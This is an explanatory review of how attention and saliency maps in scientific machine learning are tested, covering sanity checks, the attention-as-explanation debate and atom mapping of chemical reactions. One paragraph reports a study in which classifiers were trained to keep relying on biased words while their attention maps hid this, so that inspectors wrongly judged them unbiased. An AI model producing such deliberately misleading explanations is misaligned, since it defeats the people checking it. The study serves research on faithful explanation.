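# Testing attention-based explanations in scientific machine learning

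## What attention maps and saliency maps show, and how they can be tested

Chemists, biologists and physicists now routinely train neural networks to predict what they would otherwise have to measure, such as the product of a reaction or how strongly a drug binds to a protein. A large network has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it made a particular prediction. Explanation methods try to show why by scoring each part of the input. An *attention map* consists of scores that some networks compute as part of making a prediction. A *saliency map*, also called an attribution, consists of scores that a researcher computes afterwards by measuring how the prediction responds to each part of the input. Papers usually print both as pictures in which atoms, amino acids or sensor readings are shaded by score. If the darkest atoms are the ones a chemist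 would have picked, readers tend to conclude that the network has learned some real chemistry, but that conclusion takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

### How a transformer computes attention

Attention maps come mostly from transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating between languages. A transformer splits its input into elements (words in a sentence, atoms in a molecule, amino acids in a protein) and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In a layer's attention step, each element takes in information from the others, in proportions that depend on the input.

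The layer works out those shares as follows. It multiplies each element's vector by three matrices, which training has set, and so obtains three new vectors for that element: a query, a key and a value. To update element *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of every element *j* by taking their dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). It divides each resulting score by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. These results are the attention weights. Finally the layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole step reads:

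$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores smaller, since dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax function into a region where training receives almost no signal.

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own three matrices. The translation model of 2017 had eight heads per layer and six layers in the half that reads the input, so that half alone produces 48 tables of attention weights for a single sentence. When someone searches these tables for a pattern, the best match among the 48 will look better than a typical one even if no head has learned the pattern. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability only as a possible side benefit, and they illustrated it with a few heads whose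 weights appeared to reflect the grammar of a sentence.

Even within one head, the weight alone does not determine how much an input contributes, because the formula multiplies each weight by a value. Suppose an element draws on two inputs whose scaled scores are 2.2 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. If the values are the single numbers 0.1 and 5, the contributions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second input supplies 85 per cent of the result, but a map of the attention weights would show it as almost white. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed taking the size of the transformed vectors into account. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for language models, lists their proposal among the remedies for the problem of relying on raw weights.

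Quite different weights can also give the same result. If three inputs have the values 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 produce 2, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Real value vectors are longer (64 numbers per head in the 2017 model), so this happens less often with short inputs. But with more than 65 inputs, there are always other weights that give the same result.

Weights are also easy to misread from the second layer on, because the vector stored at an atom's position already contains information from other atoms. A high weight on "atom 7" is therefore a high weight on a mixture. Each layer also adds its input to its output and passes the result through another small network that processes each position separately, and neither operation appears in the attention table.

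### Saliency maps

Saliency methods start from the output. Let *S*(*x*) be the score a network gives an answer, such as "toxic", for the input *x*. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$. For each number in the input, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly.

The gradient can miss a feature that has already done its work. Take a network whose score rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would drop from 1 to 0 if the feature disappeared. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline input *b*, which stands for the absence of the feature, to the actual input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a formula which, for the *i*-th number in the input, amounts to

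$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|_{b+t(x-b)}dt$$

Here *t* marks the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and for a molecule it is far from obvious how to represent an absent atom. Two related methods that need less computation will come up again: gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the input, and leave-one-out, which deletes one element and records the change in the output.

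### Plausibility, faithfulness and scientific validity

A map can support three different claims. It is *plausible* if it agrees with what experts already believe. It is *faithful* if it agrees with the computation that produced the model's output. It is *scientifically valid* if what it indicates is true of nature, whatever the model does.

A map can be plausible to experts, faithful to the network, or correct about nature without being the other two. In an invented example, a network predicts whether a compound kills a certain bacterium. Chemists in the field believe that nitro groups kill it, but the aldehyde group actually does. The network relies on bromine instead, because the active compounds in its training data often contain it. The laboratory that supplied them often started from brominated materials. For a molecule that contains all three, a map that highlights the nitro group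 is plausible, but it is neither faithful to the network nor correct about what kills the bacterium. A map that highlights the bromine is faithful, but it is wrong about the bacterium and would seem odd to the chemists. A map that highlights the aldehyde is correct about the bacterium, but the chemists would reject it and the network never used the aldehyde.

Someone who says that a network "has learned real chemistry" is claiming both faithfulness and validity. A match with the textbook is evidence of plausibility, and of validity insofar as the textbook is right, but it does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

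The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations came from research on language models. The sciences needed a further term, because a scientific explanation can also be wrong about the underlying mechanism in nature. Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry*, added scientific correctness to the two qualities that computer scientists usually trade off: how completely an explanation describes the model and how well a person can understand it. They warned that explaining a model shows which variables have predictive power but does not give a causal account of the phenomenon. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, had similarly distinguished algorithmic explanations, which concern the causes of a model's decision, from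 scientific ones. They held that an algorithm can seldom supply an explanation without knowledge of the field.

Jürgen Bajorath, a computational chemist at the University of Bonn, distinguishes explaining a prediction from interpreting it scientifically in his 2025 article *From Scientific Theory to Duality of Predictive Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to *AI in the Natural Sciences*, a summary from his own institute, the Lamarr Institute, explanation identifies the features a model uses, while interpretation is a scientist's judgement about those features. Establishing causation requires an experiment showing that the features bring about the effect. The "duality" in the title is between models based on a scientific rationale and models based only on data patterns. In Bajorath's view, only models with a scientific rationale can reliably guide experiments.

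The University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025) illustrates the argument with a network that recognises cars by the antenna on the roof. A person who sees this explanation knows that the criterion is poor, but an alien who has never seen a car could not tell, however faithful the explanation was. Scientists who use models to find new patterns are in the alien's position. Bajorath therefore recommends checking first whether the highlighted feature could plausibly cause the property, and then making and testing the suggested molecule together with others that share the feature. The plausibility check is a sensible way to save laboratory time, but it can mislead. In the invented case above, it would have sent the chemists after the nitro group and away from the aldehyde. Only the experiment can establish whether the feature causes the property.

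Bajorath also said in April 2025 that "current AI models understand essentially nothing about chemistry". That is a sweeping remark about models as a class, and his argument needs only the weaker point that a map by itself does not distinguish a cause from a correlate. Lamens and Bajorath (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, raise a more basic difficulty, which is that there is often no independent answer to check such explanations against. They use two variants of SHAP, a popular attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features, to explain why a network correctly classified a compound as active. One variant counted an aminoisoxazole ring in favour of the prediction, and the other counted it against. The two explanations cannot both describe how the network reached its prediction, and a chemist who had run only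 one variant would not have seen the conflict.

Boge and Mosig (2025) are more hopeful. In *Put it to the Test*, they argue that explanations of models can lead to understanding of real phenomena, provided researchers make them testable, like any other scientific explanation.

### Random networks and edge detectors

One of the most influential tests of saliency maps can be run without knowing the correct explanation. Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, recomputing the saliency map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should degrade as more of the parameters are replaced. Gradient maps degraded, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the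 backward pass, produced nearly the same map for a random network as for the trained one.

In a companion test, the group shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them. The networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on their training data by memorising it, but did no better than chance on new images. Explanations of such a network should look very different from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Yet for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit.

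Integrated gradients fell in between. After several blocks of the network had lost their learned parameters, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original ranking, but the ranking by signed score lost all resemblance almost at once. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the input, and methods that do this let the shape of the input show through, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also tested an edge detector, an old algorithm that marks outlines in a picture without a model or training data. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. A map that seems to pick out the bird may therefore reflect the outlines in the photograph rather than anything the network has learned.

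*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Failing the test on one data set therefore does not rule out a method for all others. Passing shows little more than that the map depends on the network's parameters, and such a map can still misrepresent how the network uses them. Researchers still use the test on newer designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

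### The dispute over attention in language processing

A few months later, Jain and Wallace (2019) put attention maps under similar scrutiny in *Attention is not Explanation*, a study of language tasks. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary, with a single attention layer on top that combined the summaries into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

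To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with those from gradients and from leave-one-out, using a correlation coefficient where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Average agreement with gradients was 0.37 on long film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, agreement on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that mixing causes the low agreement, since the recurrent network attaches its weights to summaries that already include the neighbouring words.

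To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text a hundred times and recorded the median change in the output. In many cases the change was tiny, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed the same. Recognising diabetes in hospital notes was an exception, because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth for explaining a network either, and that they had tested only a few attention designs.

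Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention, asking only whether the weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. Erasing the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But for the main type of network, which weighs the sentences of a document, neither erasure changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the data set. They next erased inputs in order of importance until the decision changed. Whenever the network mixed words before the attention layer, the texts in which ordering by gradients needed fewer erasures outnumbered those in which ordering by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or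 better. Using different interventions, the two teams both found attention more trustworthy when the weighted vectors still belonged to single words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in August 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but disputed the evidence from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average review has about 179 weights to adjust, and the search had to preserve only one number, so it was unsurprising that substitutes could be found. Finding them did not show that any trained network would produce those weights.

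Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first fixed all attention weights at equal values. This barely hurt performance on two news tasks (on one, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so these tasks could not be used to test whether attention explains predictions. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied a great deal on diabetes notes without the diagnosis, so a successful substitution of attention weights there is less impressive.

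The third test imposed a trained network's attention weights on a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. The fourth test guided the simple model with attention weights from a full adversarial network, which was trained to imitate the original network's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The simple model's F1 scores were as follows.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Review sentences | Full reviews |
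|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the simple model learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, and the adversary's weights were much less useful on all tasks except the anaemia notes, where they had stayed closer to the original. So trained attention contains real information about which words bear on the answer. The result shows that the weights reflect the relation between words and labels in the data, but it doesn't establish faithfulness in the strict sense, because it leaves open whether the first model's decision depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged this. Their adversary did find networks that matched the original's accuracy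 with clearly different attention, though the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's substitutes, and they advised caution to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". They held that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the literature in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues had shown that when a model classifies a single text, its attention layer works much like a simple gate and the weights explain little. In translation, or in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, altering the weights damages performance, and the weights agree better with other measures of importance. The survey also reports that Neely and colleagues compared several explanation methods and found only slight agreement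 among any of them. Attention's disagreement with gradients, a part of the original case that both sides had accepted, may therefore not count against attention in particular.

Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalized attention to words such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer highlighted them, and people who inspected the maps believed that the models were unbiased. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to produce plausible but unfaithful maps. Bibal and colleagues, whose survey covers this experiment, concluded that researchers still lacked an agreed way to measure faithfulness.

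Most of this evidence concerns recurrent networks with one attention layer, and the survey cites only a few studies of many-headed transformers. One attempt to fix attention-based explanations does apply to these transformers. Brunner and colleagues showed that a table of attention weights splits into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out, as in the example with the values 1, 2 and 3. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the remaining "efficient" attention has a causal role in predicting the output on tasks that require context, and that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are mistaken. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the two original positions in this debate both rest mainly on experiments. The debate has since extended to models of gene regulation in biology.

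### The tests and what each can establish

In scientific applications, unlike in film reviews, a researcher can score a map against a *reference answer*, which is independent knowledge such as a crystal structure that shows which parts of a protein touch a drug. This score directly tests scientific validity but does not test faithfulness, because the network's prediction might not depend on the atoms that its map correctly highlights.

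The usual measure of agreement with a reference answer is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Suppose a molecule has five atoms. Two belong to the active group and score 0.40 and 0.15; the other three score 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. There are six pairs of one true and one false atom, and the true atom scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC can make a map look better than it is when true cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidate contacts are true and all 10 rank just behind 50 false ones, the AUROC is still about 0.95, although the 50 highest-scoring candidates are all wrong.

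A high score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A *simple baseline* is a score that a researcher computes from the data without the model, as with the edge detector for photographs. If marking every atom other than carbon and hydrogen also scores 0.83, the map has added no information. A *null model* keeps the architecture but removes what the model learned, for example by giving the network random parameters or shuffling its attention weights. Any agreement that remains in the null model comes from the architecture or the input.

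A *confound* is a third property that makes a map agree with the reference answer for a reason other than the mechanism the researcher has in mind. For example, attention may favour neighbouring elements, and true contacts may also be more common between neighbours. To control for this, the researcher can compare attention on true and false pairs at the same distance, or check whether attention improves a prediction that already accounts for distance. Comparing the map with a null model with random parameters does not reveal this kind of confound if the network learned its preference for neighbours during training.

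*Ablation*, unlike these comparisons, intervenes in the model's computation. The researcher switches off a component, such as an attention head, and measures how the output changes. Serrano and Smith did this on a small scale when they set attention weights to zero. A large change suggests that the network depends on the component, but removal can also put the network in a state it never met in training, which may itself change the output. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for this reason. A small change is ambiguous too, since another component may carry the same information. Physicists have applied the same idea to data. Boge and Mosig describe a group that statistically removed a physical quantity from its particle data. The classifier's performance collapsed, which showed, without any map, that the network had been using that information. In related work, supplying such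 quantities explicitly had hardly helped, which suggests that the network was already extracting them from the raw data.

*Patching* copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another. For example, a researcher can run the network on an active compound and then on a nearly identical inactive one, replacing one head's activity in the second run with its activity from the first. If the prediction moves towards "active", that head carries information that the network uses to distinguish the two compounds. Patching usually disturbs the network less than removing a component does, because the inserted activity comes from a real input, but the combination of old and new activity may still be one that never occurred in training. The result holds only for the pairs of inputs tested.

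A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to read some property, such as the charge of an atom, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. An untrained network also preserves much of its input, so the probe has to do better on the trained network than on a copy with random parameters. A network can also carry information that it never uses, so a successful probe supports a claim about how the network made its prediction only if an ablation or patching experiment backs it up.

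## Following atoms through chemical reactions

An attention map is easiest to test when every entry in it has a right answer, and chemical reactions come close to meeting that condition. Every atom in a reaction's product came from an atom in the starting materials, and an *atom map* lists these pairs. Chemists usually write reactions without atom maps, and the pairs are not always obvious. For instance, when water splits an ester into an acid and an alcohol, the acid ends up with two oxygen atoms. One was in the ester's C=O group. The other normally comes from the water, while the ester's second oxygen leaves with the alcohol, but the drawn structures would also allow these two oxygens to be swapped.

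Chemists need atom maps to see which bonds broke and which formed in a reaction. Synthesis-planning software extracts general patterns, called reaction templates, from mapped reactions and applies them to new molecules. As Chen, An and colleagues (2024) point out in *Precise atom-to-atom mapping for organic reactions*, a single wrong map can produce an invalid template, and models trained on such templates learn wrong chemistry. In carbon accounting, *CarAT* (Pajak, Walz and colleagues, 2025) uses atom maps to work out how much of a product's carbon comes from living rather than fossil sources. For toluene diisocyanate, an ingredient of polyurethane foams, the map traces seven of the nine carbon atoms to a diamine and the other two to carbon monoxide. If the carbon monoxide came from biogas, two ninths of the product's carbon would count as biogenic.

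Drawing maps by hand takes more than a minute per reaction, and patent databases hold millions of reactions. Older programs look for the largest structure that the starting materials and the product share, or for the map that changes the fewest bonds. Both searches become very slow for large molecules.

### From masked strings to an atom map

Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues (2021) introduced RXNMapper in *Extraction of Organic Chemistry Grammar from Unsupervised Learning of Chemical Reactions*. It extracts atom maps from a transformer's attention weights. Its input is SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). A reaction is written as one string, with the starting materials before an arrow and the product after it. The network trains on strings that contain no atom maps, learning to restore hidden symbols from the rest of the string.

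A network can still learn something about atom maps from this task, because most of a product consists of unchanged pieces of the starting materials. When an atom in the product is hidden, the network can restore it more easily by using attention to find the same atom in the starting materials and draw on its surroundings.

The trained network has many attention heads, but the map comes from only one. The developers used reactions with known maps to find the head whose weights, from product atoms to atoms of the starting materials, gave the best maps. Choosing the head therefore uses labels, as it does in work on protein models, although training the network does not.

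The weights of this head still have to be converted into an atom map, because two product atoms may both have their highest weight on the same starting atom. Suppose the weights on starting atoms R1 and R2 are 0.9 and 0.1 for product atom P1, and 0.6 and 0.4 for P2. RXNMapper first matches the pair with the highest weight, P1 and R1. It then removes both atoms from the table and repeats this with the remaining atoms, so P2 is matched with R2. It pairs only atoms of the same element. After each match, it also raises the weights between the neighbours of the two matched atoms, because neighbours usually stay together in a reaction. The final map therefore depends partly on chemical assumptions that the developers wrote into the procedure.

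### Errors in the reference maps

Pajak and colleagues report that, in the original tests, RXNMapper correctly mapped 99.4 per cent of 49,000 unbalanced patent reactions, whose records omit some of the substances involved. A map counted as correct if it agreed with the reference map, but later work found errors in the reference maps.

Chen and colleagues found them while testing a competing program, LocalMapper, which learns from maps drawn by chemists. They labelled 200 reactions from USPTO-50K, a set of about 50,000 reactions from US patents, and trained a network on them. The network then mapped the whole set, and they extracted a template from each predicted map. They counted a prediction as confident if its template matched one that a chemist had already verified. They then labelled examples of the most common unverified templates and trained the network again. After five rounds they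 had labelled 1,000 reactions, 2 per cent of the set, and LocalMapper made confident predictions for 97 per cent of the set. LocalMapper also uses attention, but its last attention layer is trained to output the chemists' maps, so nobody has to search for a suitable head.

RXNMapper scored 98.1 per cent against the maps supplied with the data set, and LocalMapper scored 91.5. The researchers then checked by hand 3,000 reactions that both programs had mapped with confidence. LocalMapper was right on all of them and RXNMapper on 93.6 per cent. Ester hydrolysis made up 6.6 per cent of the sample, and in all of these reactions both RXNMapper and the reference maps wrongly traced the acid's oxygen to the ester instead of the water. After correction, RXNMapper's overall accuracy fell to 96.2 per cent and LocalMapper's rose to 98.5. These figures are still estimates, because the correction covers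 only the 31 per cent of reactions that RXNMapper mapped with confidence and assumes that LocalMapper's perfect score in the sample holds for all its confident predictions.

RXNMapper made the same mistake even though it had never trained on the faulty maps, probably because the wrong map is simpler. Chen and colleagues found that many of RXNMapper's errors on patent reactions, mainly ester hydrolysis, involve fewer bond changes than the true map. The rule-based program that made the references may also have favoured small changes, and choosing the head by its agreement with those references could have reinforced the error. The confound was a shared bias toward simple maps, and it took a chemist's check to expose it.

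### RXNMapper-v2

In October 2026, Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it again in *RXNMapper-v2*. They found around 100 further unreliable reactions in USPTO-50K, including typing errors, wrong maps and reactions with several defensible maps, and concluded that the dataset was unsuitable for choosing or testing a model. The original developers had released trained networks but not the training code, so the team wrote a new training pipeline for the same architecture. They trained one network, RXNMapper-v2, on 2.8 million unmapped patent reactions and another, RXNMapper-P, on the 15 million reactions in Pistachio, a commercial database from NextMove, again without using the maps.

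To select the head, they drew up to ten reactions from each of Pistachio's 2,460 reaction classes and set aside 4,533 of them for validation. They saved each network at 150 points during training. At every checkpoint, they used each head in the last three layers to map the validation reactions, and they kept the combination of head, layer and checkpoint that did best. They were choosing among 450 pairs of layer and checkpoint, each with several heads, so the best combination's validation score will be somewhat too high. The team therefore reported accuracy on other reactions.

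They also changed the scoring. Earlier tests compared maps as text, which penalises harmless differences. For example, the two positions next to a substituent on a benzene ring are often equivalent, so a map that swaps them describes the same reaction. The new method turns the predicted and reference mapped reactions into graphs and checks whether the graphs are the same. On the Pistachio test set, the new scoring alone changed the original RXNMapper's measured accuracy by 4.92 percentage points, more than the gain from any of the new models. The team also removed reactions whose reference maps were incomplete or ambiguously formatted. The table shows the percentage of reactions that each program mapped correctly.

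| Test set | Reactions | RXNMapper | RXNMapper-v2 | RXNMapper-P | LocalMapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden" set, mapped by hand | 1,758 | 86.42 | 89.12 | 88.23 | 89.02 |
| Pistachio, all reaction classes | 13,862 | 85.10 | 87.25 | 87.96 | 80.59 |
| AstraZeneca medicinal chemistry | 103,286 | 96.79 | 97.34 | 97.35 | 94.13 |

Grandjean and colleagues conclude that careful model selection matters more than a larger training set. The small difference between the two new models supports the claim about training data. RXNMapper-P scored only 0.71 points higher than RXNMapper-v2 on Pistachio, even though it had trained on the whole database, including the unmapped strings of the test reactions. The evidence that selection caused the main improvement is weaker, because RXNMapper-v2 differs from the original RXNMapper in both its training run and the choice of head. Choosing a new head in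 the original network would separate the effects of these two changes.

LocalMapper's lower scores also need careful interpretation. On the hand-mapped set, it differs from RXNMapper-v2 by only about two reactions. It falls behind only on the two sets whose reference maps came from NextMove. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that LocalMapper performs worse outside the patent data it was trained on, which is plausible. But NextMove's software also produced the USPTO-50K maps that Chen and colleagues found to be wrong. Unless later versions corrected the problem, some of LocalMapper's correct answers may have been scored as errors.

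The error rate varies by reaction type. The next table gives the percentage of wrong maps for the larger classes in the Pistachio test set, calculated from the published error counts.

| Reaction type | Reactions | RXNMapper | RXNMapper-v2 | RXNMapper-P | LocalMapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidations | 603 | 21.1 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| Forming rings that contain nitrogen, oxygen or sulphur | 2,494 | 19.5 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
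| Exchanging one functional group for another | 2,804 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 19.9 |
| Forming carbon–carbon bonds | 2,727 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 21.1 |
| Acylations | 1,269 | 14.6 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| Attaching carbon groups to other elements | 1,974 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 13.9 |
| Reductions | 679 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Removing protecting groups | 741 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

LocalMapper's high error rate on protecting groups is consistent with the suspicion about the references, because chemists often remove a protecting ester by hydrolysis. No class went from mostly wrong to mostly right in the new models. All four programs failed on the same 824 reactions, about 6 per cent of the test set.

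Rearrangements remain especially difficult. In a Cope rearrangement, a chain of six carbon atoms has a double bond at each end. The single bond in the middle breaks, the two ends join, and the double bonds shift inwards. The product can look as if a side group had moved, and the programs tend to map it that way. They match atoms with similar surroundings and miss that the whole skeleton has been reorganised. RXNMapper's bonus for keeping neighbours together may add to the problem. However, the new models corrected an error in the example of a Mitsunobu reaction, which joins an acid and an alcohol into an ester. The original RXNMapper and LocalMapper both removed the wrong oxygen.

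### Attention as a predictor and as an explanation

Tests of RXNMapper support the claim that, after training on masked strings, one attention head contains enough information to map most reactions correctly. This claim is narrower than the one in Chemistry World's *Artificial intelligence works out the grammar of chemical reactions*, which described the original RXNMapper as a "genuine source of knowledge" from which chemists could extract general rules. The map is itself the prediction, and researchers score it against reference maps as they would any other prediction.

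An explanation must also be faithful. An attention map used to explain a predicted yield should show what that prediction depended on. RXNMapper's accuracy does not even show that the network relies on the chosen head to restore hidden symbols. Ablating the head would test that. Someone who only wants atom maps does not need the test, because the head is useful for that purpose even if the rest of the network does not rely on it.

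A network with attention between starting materials and products also does not necessarily learn the atom map. In *3DReact*, van Gerwen, Briling and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict energy barriers, which largely determine how fast reactions run. As they expected, atom maps helped on a varied set of about 12,000 reactions. The average error was 4.93 kilocalories per mole with the true maps, 6.03 with maps from RXNMapper and 6.56 with none. The researchers then built a version that had no map but could use attention to match atoms in the starting materials with atoms in the product. It did no better than the version with neither a map nor this attention, on this data set or on two others.

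Van Gerwen and colleagues tested whether the attention module could learn to map atoms by training it directly on the true maps. Its accuracy levelled off at about 70 per cent. They infer that the module could have provided a rough map, but that training on barriers did not lead the network to learn one. This evidence is indirect, because they did not score the barrier network's attention weights against the true maps. The comparison with RXNMapper is also loose, since that network was larger and had been trained on millions of reactions. Still, the true maps would have reduced the error by a quarter, and the network did not learn a usable substitute. This suggests that a network does not necessarily learn a piece of chemistry just because it would help with the task.

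### Chemical roles read from pictures and peak weights

Some of the researchers behind RXNMapper made a less well-tested claim about attention in a related paper, *Mapping the Space of Chemical Reactions Using Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Schwaller, Probst and colleagues, 2020). They trained a transformer to sort reactions into 792 classes, and it matched the reference labels in 98.2 per cent of cases. They printed the attention weights for two reactions and observed that the larger weights fell on the atoms where the reaction takes place and on reagents typical of the class. This pattern may hold in general, but the classifier's accuracy is not evidence for it. They could have tested it by counting how often the heaviest weights fell on reacting atoms across the test set and comparing the result with a random network.

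In *Bridging the Gap between Chemical Reaction Pretraining and Conditional Molecule Generation*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) see a more specific rule in such pictures. On a benzene ring, chemists call the position next to a substituent *ortho*, the next one *meta* and the opposite one *para*. The paper states that a strongly electron-withdrawing group makes the ortho position more reactive, and that the model captures this "fundamental chemical rule" by directing attention there. But whether the rule holds depends on the reaction. Electron-withdrawing groups activate the ortho and para positions when an electron-rich reagent displaces a group from the ring. In the Friedel–Crafts reactions discussed below, where the incoming group is electron-poor, they direct it to the meta position. A picture that highlighted the meta position could therefore have been presented just as easily as evidence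 of chemical knowledge.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Ortho atoms are close to the substituent, so a general preference for nearby atoms would highlight them too. Qiang and colleagues had also trained the model to predict which atoms react, so we would expect some attention to reactive atoms. They reported no score over many molecules, no comparison with ortho atoms on rings without such a group, and no null model. They did not intervene to show that the model's predictions depend on these weights.

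*ChemFusion* (Han and Zhou, July 2026) infers chemical roles from statistics instead of pictures. The model predicts the yields of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, in which a palladium catalyst joins a nitrogen atom to a carbon ring. It condenses 92 electronic properties of the ingredients into one vector, and eight attention heads use this vector to weight all the atoms in the mixture. On held-out reactions, its root-mean-square error was 6.22 percentage points of yield. A network that used only the electronic properties had an error of 7.37, and one that also used an average over all the atoms had an error of 7.92. This is good evidence that the attention layer improves the predictions.

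The claims about what individual heads do are much less secure. For each reaction and head, Han and Zhou recorded the largest attention weight. In heads 2 and 6, it averaged more than 0.99 and hardly varied. They inferred that these heads attend to something present in every reaction, and proposed the palladium atom. In head 5, the largest weight averaged 0.85 and varied more. They took this to mean that the head spreads its attention to measure how crowded the surroundings are.

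A head's peak weight can stay constant across reactions while the atom receiving it changes. For example, a head could put 0.99 on palladium in one reaction and 0.99 on a carbon atom of the base in the next. Listing which atom received the weight would have resolved this, but Han and Zhou report only the size of the peak. Even if the target were constant, it might not be palladium, since every reaction in this data set also uses the same amine, 4-methylaniline. It is also unclear whether palladium was in the input, because one description of the coordinates lists substrates, ligands, bases and additives but no catalyst, although an equation includes one.

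Peak weights near 1 can also arise without chemical specialisation. The softmax function produces them whenever one score is several units higher than the rest, which can happen if the vectors entering the layer are large. Comparisons with heads that have random parameters, or that were trained on shuffled yields, would show how much of the pattern remains without chemical learning. Ablating heads 2 and 6 would show whether the predictions depend on them. Head 5 could be tested by checking whether its weights spread out more as the molecules become bulkier.

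Han and Zhou also cite as support reactions on which ChemFusion did far better than the network without coordinates. They chose these from the cases with the largest differences, so the examples cannot show how often the model predicts the effect of crowding correctly. In their main pair, the bulkier mixture yielded 19 per cent and the other 60 per cent, and ChemFusion predicted 23 and 54. However, the mixtures differ in their bases as well as their additives, so bulk is not the only thing that changed. Han and Zhou call the role of palladium a hypothesis, but they state without qualification in their abstract that the model learns to identify and penalise crowding.

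### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

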